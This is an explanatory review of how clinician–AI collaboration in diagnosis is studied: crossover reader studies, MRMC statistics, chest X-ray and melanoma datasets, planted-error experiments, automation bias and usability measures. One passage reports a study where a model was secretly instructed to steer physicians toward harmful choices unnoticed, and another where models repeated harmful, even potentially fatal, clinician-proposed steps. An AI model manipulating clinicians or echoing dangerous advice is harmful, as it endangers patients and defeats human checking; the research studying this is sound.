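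In a crossover study, every reader judges every case twice, once with AI and once without. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* describes a typical example, which tested colored maps that AI lays over heart scans. The researchers split six readers into two groups and 119 cases into two sets. In the first session, one group read set A with the maps and set B without them, while the other group did the reverse. At least two weeks later, the groups swapped, for a total of 1,428 readings (6 × 119 × 2). This design spreads any improvement from practice over both conditions.

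Some researchers instead have everyone read without AI first. In *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model*, 32 radiologists each read 2,848 brain scans unaided and, after a gap, read them all again with AI. Because the unaided reading comes first, nobody can remember the AI's answer while doing it. But this order also counts any improvement from practice as a benefit of the AI, and collecting more readings (this study had 182,272) doesn't separate the two.

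A gap between readings limits how much readers remember about the cases. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* covers crossover studies with gaps from a few hours to two months, and cites a recommendation of at least two weeks. Readers may remember difficult cases for much longer, but over a very long gap their standards for calling a case abnormal may drift. In a crossover, memory probably makes AI look less useful than it is, since a reader who recalls the AI's answer during a later unaided reading still benefits from it. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a 2026 study with three radiologists, had no formal gap and instead shuffled the cases and spread the sessions over several days.

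Finally, researchers need an endpoint, the measure for comparing the two conditions. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, a course from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends asking readers first for a yes-or-no decision about the patient, which gives sensitivity and specificity, and then for a score, which gives the AUC. Gallas advises against asking for true probabilities, because the score only has to rank the cases. The AUC therefore can't reveal overconfidence. For example, a reader who gives every sick patient a 99% chance of disease and every healthy patient a 90% chance has a perfect AUC.

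### Why ordinary tests mislead

Several readers may misread the same hard scan, and a reader who uses AI badly may do so on every scan. An ordinary significance test, such as a t-test on all the readings, assumes that the readings are independent, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

MRMC analysis divides the uncertainty by its source. For the average gain in accuracy from AI, a simplified version of the formula is:

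Variance of the average gain = V(readers) ÷ R + V(cases) ÷ C + V(rest) ÷ (R × C)

R is the number of readers and C is the number of cases. V(readers) is how much the true gain varies between readers, and V(cases) is how much it varies between cases. V(rest) is the variation specific to one reader on one case, including chance. Gallas's formula for the AUC has seven terms because it treats patients with and without the disease separately.

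Suppose six readers judge 100 cases with and without AI. The gain from AI varies with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between readers, 20 between cases and 40 for the remaining variation, so the three variances are 16, 400 and 1,600. The variance of the average gain is then 16 ÷ 6 + 400 ÷ 100 + 1,600 ÷ 600, or about 9.3, and its square root, the standard error, is about 3.1 points. A t-test that treats the 600 pairs of readings as independent would give a standard error of only 1.8 points. An average gain of 4 points would therefore be statistically significant in the t-test but not in the MRMC analysis.

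Adding more cases can't fully solve this problem. With six readers, the first term stays at 2.7, so the standard error never falls below 1.6 points. A six-reader study can establish that those six people did better with the AI, but it would need more readers to show that radiologists in general would.

Because several readers judge the same cases, researchers can separate how much the gain varies between readers from how much it varies between cases. They average each reader's gain over the cases to measure the first, and each case's gain over the readers to measure the second. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* notes that having every reader judge every case in both conditions is the most efficient layout for a given number of readers and cases, though cheaper layouts exist.

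A crossover design also cancels out differences in skill between readers, because each reader's accuracy with AI is compared with their own accuracy without it. If radiologists' unaided accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a comparison of six radiologists using AI with six others working unaided has a standard error of 5.8 points from skill differences alone.

### The chest X-ray and melanoma datasets

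Two public datasets record results for unaided clinicians, assisted clinicians and the model alone on the same cases. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger one, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI model, CheXpert, estimated the probability of 14 findings from the image alone, while the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history for some cases. Five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied the reference diagnoses.

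Moehring and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, each radiologist read 60 cases once, 15 with AI only, 15 with the patient's clinical history only, 15 with both and 15 with neither. In the second, radiologists from a Vietnamese health system read the same 60 cases in four sessions at least two weeks apart, judging each case once under each of the four conditions. In the third, radiologists from companies that read scans remotely all judged 50 cases first without AI and then the same 50 with it.

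The melanoma data come from Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. They asked 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each clinician judged 14 different images, seven of each kind, in three phases: without AI, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis plus an explanation. The explanation named the suspicious features and marked them on the image. At least two weeks separated the phases, and the researchers didn't tell the clinicians that they would see the same images again. Biopsies had confirmed the diagnosis of every lesion.

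Khosravi and Huo reanalyzed both datasets in September 2026, using the second and third chest X-ray experiments. They scored each answer with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the truth y, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Since a lower Brier score is better, they subtracted it from 1:

Reward = 1 − (p − y)²

A clinician who assigns an 80% probability of melanoma scores 0.96 if the lesion is a melanoma and 0.36 if it is a harmless mole. Answering 50% every time scores 0.75. Unlike the AUC, this measure penalizes overconfidence.

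The table gives the average gains, with standard errors in parentheses. "Four sessions" is the second chest X-ray experiment and "fixed order" is the third.

| Setting | Readings | Assisted minus unaided | Assisted minus model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, four sessions, no history | 1,980 | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) |
| Chest X-ray, four sessions, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) |
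| Chest X-ray, fixed order, no history | 875 | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) |
| Chest X-ray, fixed order, with history | 875 | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) |
| Melanoma, AI diagnosis | 1,508 | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) |
| Melanoma, AI diagnosis and explanation | 1,508 | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) |

In all six settings, covering 8,723 readings, assisted clinicians did better on average than unaided ones and worse than the model alone. The gain over unaided work is statistically significant in both melanoma settings and in the two chest X-ray settings without a history. The shortfall against the model is significant at the two-sided 5% level in five settings and narrowly misses that level in the melanoma setting without explanations.

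The gains differ greatly in size. The melanoma gain of 0.084 equals the gain from raising a clinician's estimated probability of disease from 60% to about 72.5% for a patient who has it. The first chest X-ray gain, 0.0056, is like raising that estimate from 80% to about 81.5%, which would rarely change what the clinician does.

The six results also come from only three groups of readers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both melanoma rows use the same unaided answers, and the first two rows use the same Vietnamese radiologists. The standard errors account for similarity among one clinician's readings, but not for several clinicians judging the same case. In the melanoma data, 1,508 readings cover 196 images, so each model prediction is counted nearly eight times on average. A full MRMC analysis would probably give wider margins of error, especially for the comparison with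 the model.

The order of the readings may explain part of the gains. Gains were three to four times as large in the fixed-order chest X-ray experiment as in the four-session one. Practice or a second look at the same film could have caused the difference, but the two experiments also drew radiologists from different places, and some in the fixed-order experiment could earn bonuses for accuracy. The melanoma phases also had a fixed order.

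The comparison with the model also depends on the reference diagnosis. In the chest X-ray data, a Vietnamese radiologist who labels a finding differently from the New York panel scores lower, even if the difference reflects local convention. The melanoma result doesn't have this weakness, because biopsies established the diagnoses.

### Where the melanoma readers lost ground

Chanda and colleagues' results help explain why assisted clinicians were less accurate than the model. The clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 66.2% unaided and 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, while the model alone scored 81%. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis agreed with it on 77.1% of images overall and on 63% of those where it was wrong.

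These figures imply that for every 100 images, the model got about 81 right and clinicians rejected about 16 of those correct answers. The model got about 19 wrong and clinicians caught about 7 of them. That leaves about 72 correct (81 − 16 + 7), close to the score the researchers measured. Clinicians rejected a larger share of the wrong answers (37%) than of the right ones (about 20%), but they still scored lower than the model because it was right about four times as often as it was wrong.

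Explanations increased clinicians' agreement with the model, both overall and when it was wrong, although the second increase could be due to chance. Balanced accuracy rose slightly, to 73.2%, but not significantly. In Khosravi and Huo's reanalysis, however, which used the Brier score, explanations reduced the average gain. The difference might arise because clinicians' confidence rose by about 12% with explanations, and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes. Another possible cause is how the score was computed. Chanda and colleagues recorded a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 1 to 10, which have to be converted into a probability, and the score depends on the conversion.

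A later reader study did find a benefit from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists, who each judged 16 images, by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. This estimate is compatible with the earlier study's 0.9 points, so explanations may have a small effect that studies of this size only sometimes detect.

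### How far readers differ

An average gain can hide clinicians whom the AI makes worse. Chanda and colleagues compared 109 clinicians with and without the AI's diagnosis and found that 77 improved, 31 got worse and one stayed the same. But each clinician's score was based on 14 images, so a single image moves it by about seven percentage points. Even if the AI helped everyone equally, many would appear to get worse by chance.

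Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed the first two chest X-ray experiments, which covered 140 radiologists and 15 diagnostic tasks. They measured error as the gap between the radiologist's probability and the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, individual radiologists had average errors between about 6 and 14 points. The effect of AI ranged from reducing the error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from a reduction of 5.6 points to an increase of 8.9.

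Some of that spread is noise, so Yu and colleagues moved each radiologist's estimate toward the average, moving less reliable estimates further. After this adjustment, the half who benefited more improved by 0.47 points on average and the other half got worse by 0.36. The overall effect was close to zero because AI helped some radiologists and harmed others.

Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI, separately or together, did not predict which readers would benefit from AI. Unaided skill didn't reliably predict who would benefit either, which contradicts the common belief that AI mainly helps weaker readers.

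The belief that weaker radiologists benefit more from AI can arise from a statistical error. A radiologist who has bad luck on 30 unaided cases looks weak, and then seems to improve with AI because the bad luck doesn't repeat. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring skill on some cases and the benefit of AI on others. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add about a third of a point of benefit. When they used separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

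The model's accuracy on a case mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 17 points. Such large mistakes were rare, affecting 371 judgments, compared with 176,130 in the accurate group. The model made these errors naturally, and they may fall on cases that are also hard for people, so we can't tell from them how clinicians would have handled the same cases with good advice. Experiments that plant wrong advice address this problem.

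*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* also compared experts with nonexperts. In the study, 61 readers from 53 centers in 17 countries read scans with and without AI. The researchers divided 360 examinations into six sets of 60, and 8 to 11 readers judged each set in a crossover design. Tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up provided the reference diagnosis. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, a review that covers the study, reports that the AUC rose from 0.882 without AI to 0.916 with it. Both groups improved, nonexperts more than experts.

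This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' findings, but the studies differ in several ways. The prostate researchers grouped readers by how many scans they had read, not by their unaided scores, so bad luck on the unaided readings can't explain the larger gain among nonexperts. The task was also narrower than making 15 different diagnoses from chest X-rays, and the developers had recalibrated the AI on 420 similar examinations. Experience may predict benefit for one tool and not for another, so a hospital can't assume that either result will apply to its own.

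*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, a smaller study from 2026, found no benefit from a commercial prostate tool. Six readers judged 100 patients and had an AUC of 0.87 with AI and 0.86 without it. Residents changed their scores 19 times, compared with 9 for radiologists with basic experience and 7 for experts, but more changes don't necessarily mean more improvement. The reported p-value of 0.734 suggests a standard error of roughly 0.03 for the difference in AUC, so the study could easily have missed a gain like the 0.034 in the international study. Its patients were consecutive rather than selected, however, so they were closer to those a hospital sees.

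### Does laboratory reading match practice?

Enriching a study with positive cases changes how readers behave. Gallas describes a direct test of this, VIPER, in which radiologists read mammograms from sets where 11%, 29% or 50% of the women had cancer. The researchers told readers what kind of patients each set contained. As cancer became more common, readers called more women back for further tests, so sensitivity rose and specificity fell. The AUC hardly changed. An enriched study can therefore give a usable AUC, but its sensitivity and specificity may differ from those in a clinic.

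Enrichment also makes an AI's alarms correct more often than they would be in practice. If half of the patients have cancer, nine in ten alarms from a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity are correct. If 5 in 1,000 patients have cancer, about one in 23 is correct. Readers may therefore learn to follow the AI's alarms in a study when they would soon ignore them in clinical practice.

VIPER, a large and careful reader study without AI advice, gives another reason for caution because its results differed from what happened in clinics. Its mammograms came from a trial that compared digital images with film in 42,760 women. Among women with dense breasts, the trial found a large advantage for digital images, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.68. VIPER's readers judged images from 716 of the trial's participants in a laboratory, producing 20,382 readings, and showed no difference between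 digital and film. The reader study may have missed a real advantage, or the trial may have overestimated it.

Reading times are even harder to transfer from the laboratory to routine work. Khosravi and Huo give an average of 176 seconds for an unaided chest X-ray reading and 117 seconds, a third less, for an assisted one. The number of readings in that part of their analysis matches the fixed-order experiment, where radiologists had already seen each film before getting the AI's help. They also had to enter probabilities through an interface that covered 104 possible findings. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, a study of 21,152 chest X-rays in routine work, excluded readings longer than 51 seconds as outliers. The apparent saving of 59 seconds in the laboratory is therefore longer than nearly all complete readings in that hospital.

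The melanoma study doesn't allow a fair time comparison either. In the unaided phase, clinicians had to choose features from a list and outline them on the image, which took up to 30 minutes for 15 images. When they were shown the AI's diagnosis, they only had to give their answer and two ratings, which took 10 to 12 minutes.

A laboratory study may also leave out human work that the AI depends on. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study in which ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. In the more accurate setup, GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the key findings. At a hospital, a radiologist would first have to look at the scan and write that description, and any measure of efficiency would have to include the time this takes.

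Readers know that researchers are watching and that their answers won't affect a patient's care. They might concentrate harder than usual when unaided, which would leave less for the AI to improve, or they might take less care and rely on the AI more. Moehring and colleagues paid some of their radiologists for accuracy, but payment doesn't fully replace responsibility for a patient. Uptake is also close to 100% in a laboratory because the AI output is already on the screen, so a reader study can't show whether busy clinicians would open it.

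Reader studies are valuable because no other design shows every reader the same cases both with and without AI. In a clinic, a doctor decides about a patient once and treatment follows. A trial can compare patients whose doctors had AI with patients whose doctors didn't, but it can't show what the same doctor would have decided about the same patient with and without AI. Using past cases makes that comparison possible and, as Moehring and colleagues point out, avoids the ethical problems of experimenting on high-stakes decisions.

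A study is much harder to interpret when readers judge different cases with and without AI. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 films unaided and then 50 different films with AI. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and their time fell from 3,279 to 1,926 seconds. The AI may have caused both changes, but the second set of films may have been easier, and the radiologists had just practiced on the first 50. A crossover study with the same number of radiologists would have addressed both concerns.

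Tools meant to catch oversights could help more in practice than in a laboratory study, even though the study's readers have time, training and the AI's output in front of them. A rested radiologist with a short list of cases may overlook very little, while one at the end of a night shift may overlook much more, and that is when a second look from an AI could help most.

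## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

An accurate model rarely gives clinicians a wrong answer to follow, so an ordinary reader study reveals little about over-reliance. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis, for 1,300 assessments in all. They corrected 384 of their initial errors. In just 13 assessments, they started with a correct diagnosis, saw a different one from the AI and ended up wrong. Thirteen cases are too few to show whether junior doctors are more easily misled than professors, or whether a warning would help.

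If a model is wrong in 5% of cases, a researcher who waits for natural errors needs about 2,000 readings to collect 100 of them. Natural errors may also fall on cases that are hard for people, so a clinician who gives the model's wrong answer might have given it anyway. Suppose 50% of clinicians who see the model's wrong diagnosis give the same diagnosis, and 40% of those who don't see it do too. Only ten percentage points can then be due to the model.

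Many researchers therefore plant errors. They write wrong advice for some of the cases and decide at random which clinicians see it.

### How researchers plant an error

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short written descriptions of patients. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, researchers gave GPT-4 a medical textbook and had it draft fictional cases with correct diagnoses, plus deliberately wrong alternatives where the experiment required them. They checked the diagnoses against the textbook. A physician then confirmed that each patient was plausible and that each piece of advice was right or wrong as intended.

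The wrong advice has to be tempting, but the case also has to contain enough information to reject it. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an example from a trial in Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The planted advice was that she had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), in which the nerve cells that control muscles die. It cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case.

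Because clinicians are randomly assigned to receive wrong advice, a large enough difference in accuracy between the groups must come from the advice. The meaning of that difference depends on what wrong advice is compared with. Suppose clinicians are 75% accurate unaided, 85% accurate with correct advice and 70% accurate with wrong advice. A study that compares wrong advice with correct advice would find a gap of 15 points, but wrong advice lowers accuracy by only 5 points compared with no advice.

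Wrong advice about a real patient could injure someone, so these experiments use invented or past cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with critical care physicians, measured only simulated outcomes. Its participants read about the risks before agreeing to take part and could leave at any time. Researchers usually can't tell participants in advance that they have planted errors in the advice, because participants would start looking for them.

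The same precaution limits what the experiments can show. A participant who accepts a wrong diagnosis in a vignette usually doesn't learn that it was wrong, whereas in a hospital the treatment may fail or a later test may contradict the diagnosis. Experiments that include such feedback can test whether clinicians learn from it.

### Physicians who saw outcomes that contradicted the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments of this kind in which physicians treated fictional patients for an invented disease. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and relied on their word that they were doctors. After exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks, the first experiment had 105 physicians with an average of 13.1 years of experience, and the second had 118 with an average of 10.6 years.

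Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The AI's labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%, and in the second it did nothing.

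| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The labels had large effects, measured here by Cohen's d (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across physicians). For the share treated, d was 0.91 in the first experiment and 0.95 in the second. For the effectiveness ratings, it was 0.70 and 0.69.

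In the first experiment, physicians treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labeled "low" than of the 30 labeled "high". Going untreated lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

The physicians also made the labels look correct by following them. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover on average, compared with 14 of the 30 "low" patients, because more of the "high" group received the drug. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, the physician had to compare treated patients under one label with treated patients under the other.

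In the second experiment, the labels couldn't create such a difference, since 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did. On average, each physician left about 19 "low" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. Physicians still rated the drug as moderately effective for "low" patients and more effective for the other group.

Some of the overrating may come from how physicians understood the question. The ratings for "high" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, so many physicians may have reported that figure instead of the difference the drug made. This wouldn't explain the gap of about 20 points between the labels, because treated patients recovered equally often under both. The gap is a better measure of the AI's influence than the overrating, since no group of physicians treated patients without labels.

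Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish bias from reasonable deference. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that someone had validated the AI. A sample of sixty patients is also too small to rule out a modest difference between the groups. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 "high" and 17 "low" patients, so the difference in their recovery rates has a margin of error of nearly 30 points. But the evidence in the second experiment was strong enough to show that the drug's effect was far smaller than 67 points.

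Physicians in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability and reported their attitudes toward AI, but neither measure predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions. A hospital that only asks its doctors whether they trust a tool may therefore learn little about how they use it.

### Is over-reliance specific to AI?

Vinas and colleagues had run a similar task in 2025 with anonymous internet users. They did not attribute the classification to an AI, but participants made the same mistakes. This suggests that an authoritative label can mislead people whatever its source, though neither set of experiments directly compared AI labels with labels from other sources.

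*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study of internal medicine doctors who teach at medical schools. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from AI or a specialist. Much of what researchers call over-reliance on AI may therefore be ordinary deference to advice that sounds expert.

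If doctors follow advice from an AI and from a colleague equally often, that doesn't prove they over-rely on both equally, because they could still be better at spotting the colleague's mistakes. A hospital also has to consider how often the AI is wrong compared with the specialist it would replace, and whether the AI repeats the same mistake across thousands of patients.

### Trials of language-model advice with errors

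A language model gives fluent reasons for its advice, which might make its errors harder to reject. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how well trained doctors resist such errors. This is the Pakistani trial that included the woman with myasthenia gravis, and it ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

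Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning based on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

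Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The researchers also scored each physician's leading diagnosis, with 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and 0 for a wrong one, according to MedPath's copy of the trial registration. The average scores for the leading diagnosis were 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

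These averages understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Three of the six cases in the flawed-advice group had correct recommendations, so if those were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes physicians who never saw the errors. But the trial had no unaided group, so it can't show that physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

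In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased answers markedly reduced that gain. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers secretly instructed a model to steer physicians toward harmful choices on past cases, and most of the physicians it misled reported nothing unusual.

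### Do planted errors exaggerate the harm?

Half of the cases in Qazi's flawed-advice group contained an error, a far higher rate than a useful model would have. Suppose correct advice raises a clinician's accuracy by 5 points and wrong advice lowers it by 20. If half of the advice is wrong, the clinician loses 7.5 points on average. If 5% is wrong, the clinician gains 3.75 points, and the break-even rate is 20%. An experiment with many planted errors therefore can't show the net effect of a real tool. Its useful results are the separate effects of right and wrong advice, which an evaluator can combine using the tool's own error rate.

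Clinicians who keep seeing mistakes may start to check the advice, so an experiment with many errors could underestimate how often they would miss a rare one. Some researchers therefore start with correct advice to build trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

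| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists from wrong advice. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and its error rate was artificial. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so the harm relative to having no AI was probably smaller.

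The kind of error also matters. A planted error that contradicts a blood test the doctor can see may be easier to catch than a natural error on an ambiguous scan, or harder if the researchers wrote it to be persuasive. Experiments can deliberately vary the kind of error. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 study, a simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 tissue samples but was wrong on all ten samples with one mix of cells. This resembles a model that works well overall but fails in one group of patients.

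### What explanations, warnings and training changed

In a 2023 JAMA experiment that Bihorac describes, Jabbour and colleagues tested developers' common suggestion that doctors who can see a model's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad. The participants, 457 clinicians in 13 US states, judged cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of that loss.

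A written explanation can tell a clinician more than a highlighted area, which shows which part of the image the model used but not why it reached its conclusion. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment, compared several explanation formats. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each judged 20 real cases with scans, typing their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. A differential diagnosis, which lists several possible diseases, made them more likely to follow wrong advice. One possible reason is that doctors can check each step of an argument against the scan, while a list of alternatives seems thorough but gives them little to check.

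Explanations can also lead people to accept errors. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment with skin images in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good for primary care physicians and laypeople. In the melanoma reader study, explanations made clinicians agree with the model more often overall.

Warnings seem to work better when they are specific to the case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians access to ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six vignettes, again with errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. The rating was the average judgment of three other language models. Physicians who saw these signals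 scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9).

That trial can't show which of the two signals helped, but other evidence points to the traffic light. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance described in one of five ways. Seeing how the AI had done on earlier cases similar to the current one improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but seeing its overall accuracy didn't. Only the record on similar cases helps a doctor choose which advice to check. However, a traffic light based on other models will turn green if all the models make the same mistake, which is when the doctor most needs a warning.

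A general warning may still help people who would otherwise assume the AI is always right. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a 2026 study, had 175 university students play clinicians looking for a fictional disease. The researchers told some students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the rest no figure. Warning students about errors reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. Evidence from practicing doctors would be more convincing, since most of these students were about 18 and had no clinical knowledge.

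The evidence on training is weaker. Every physician in Qazi's 2025 trial took a 20-hour training course, so the trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained doctors, but not whether the course made this less likely. Another common proposal is to have doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their judgment first didn't improve their overall accuracy, but evaluators still need that first answer to measure how often doctors change their answers after seeing the AI's.

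### When the clinician influences the model

Clinicians can also influence the AI, because a language model may receive a clinician's opinion before it gives its own. Lopez, Everett and colleagues measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), testing 21 configurations of eight models on 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model first assessed the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

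When the clinician's list came from an expert and contained the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 points more often on average. Some of this gain comes from the models repeating the list. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often, and the decline was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

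The misleading lists also included harmful next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose. Expert raters graded each step by the worst harm it could cause. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that could lead to death. When the researchers ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs, the figure fell to 5.3%. Repeated runs cost more, and the filter could discard good suggestions that appear only occasionally. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also recovered accuracy in the three models tested, without losing the benefit of expert input.

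Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that, in tests of 20 language models, errors in realistic hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media conversations did. A mistaken diagnosis in a patient's record could therefore influence a model even if the doctor using the model has no opinion about the diagnosis.

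An AI's agreement with a physician is a weaker check if the AI has already seen the physician's diagnoses, because it may simply repeat them. Bihorac describes a randomized trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases with an AI, either giving their opinion first or getting the AI's first. Their reasoning scores were 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, an AI that had seen the physician's three diagnoses repeated all of them 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped completely 3% of the time.

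A doctor who names the wrong disease and sees the AI repeat it may become more confident without gaining any new evidence. Lopez and colleagues simulated the clinicians' side of the conversation, so they didn't measure how often this happens. An experiment could measure it by putting the error in the doctor's notes instead of in the AI's advice. Evaluators also need to run the model without the clinician's opinion to measure how it performs alone, and to record what the clinician typed before the model answered. Otherwise they may count the model's repetition of the clinician's opinion as independent support for the diagnosis.

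## Usability tests, eye tracking and workload measures

An experiment with planted errors can show that a doctor followed wrong advice, but not whether the doctor checked it first. One doctor may have read the explanation and found it convincing, while another never looked back at the patient's chart. A developer would have to fix different things in the two cases. Process measures help distinguish these cases by recording what clinicians do, look at, say and feel while they use a tool.

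| Instrument | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Observed usability test | Where users get stuck, misread the output or make dangerous errors | How often this happens in ordinary work, and whether decisions improve |
| Thinking aloud | The reasons users give as they work | Reasoning they don't put into words |
| Screen and click timing | How long a case takes and which features people use | Why they paused or clicked |
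| Eye tracking | Where people look and for how long | Whether they understood or believed what they saw |
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | How demanding the work felt | Whether it felt easier because the tool helped or because people checked less |
| Trust survey | Attitudes toward the tool | Whether people follow its advice, and when |

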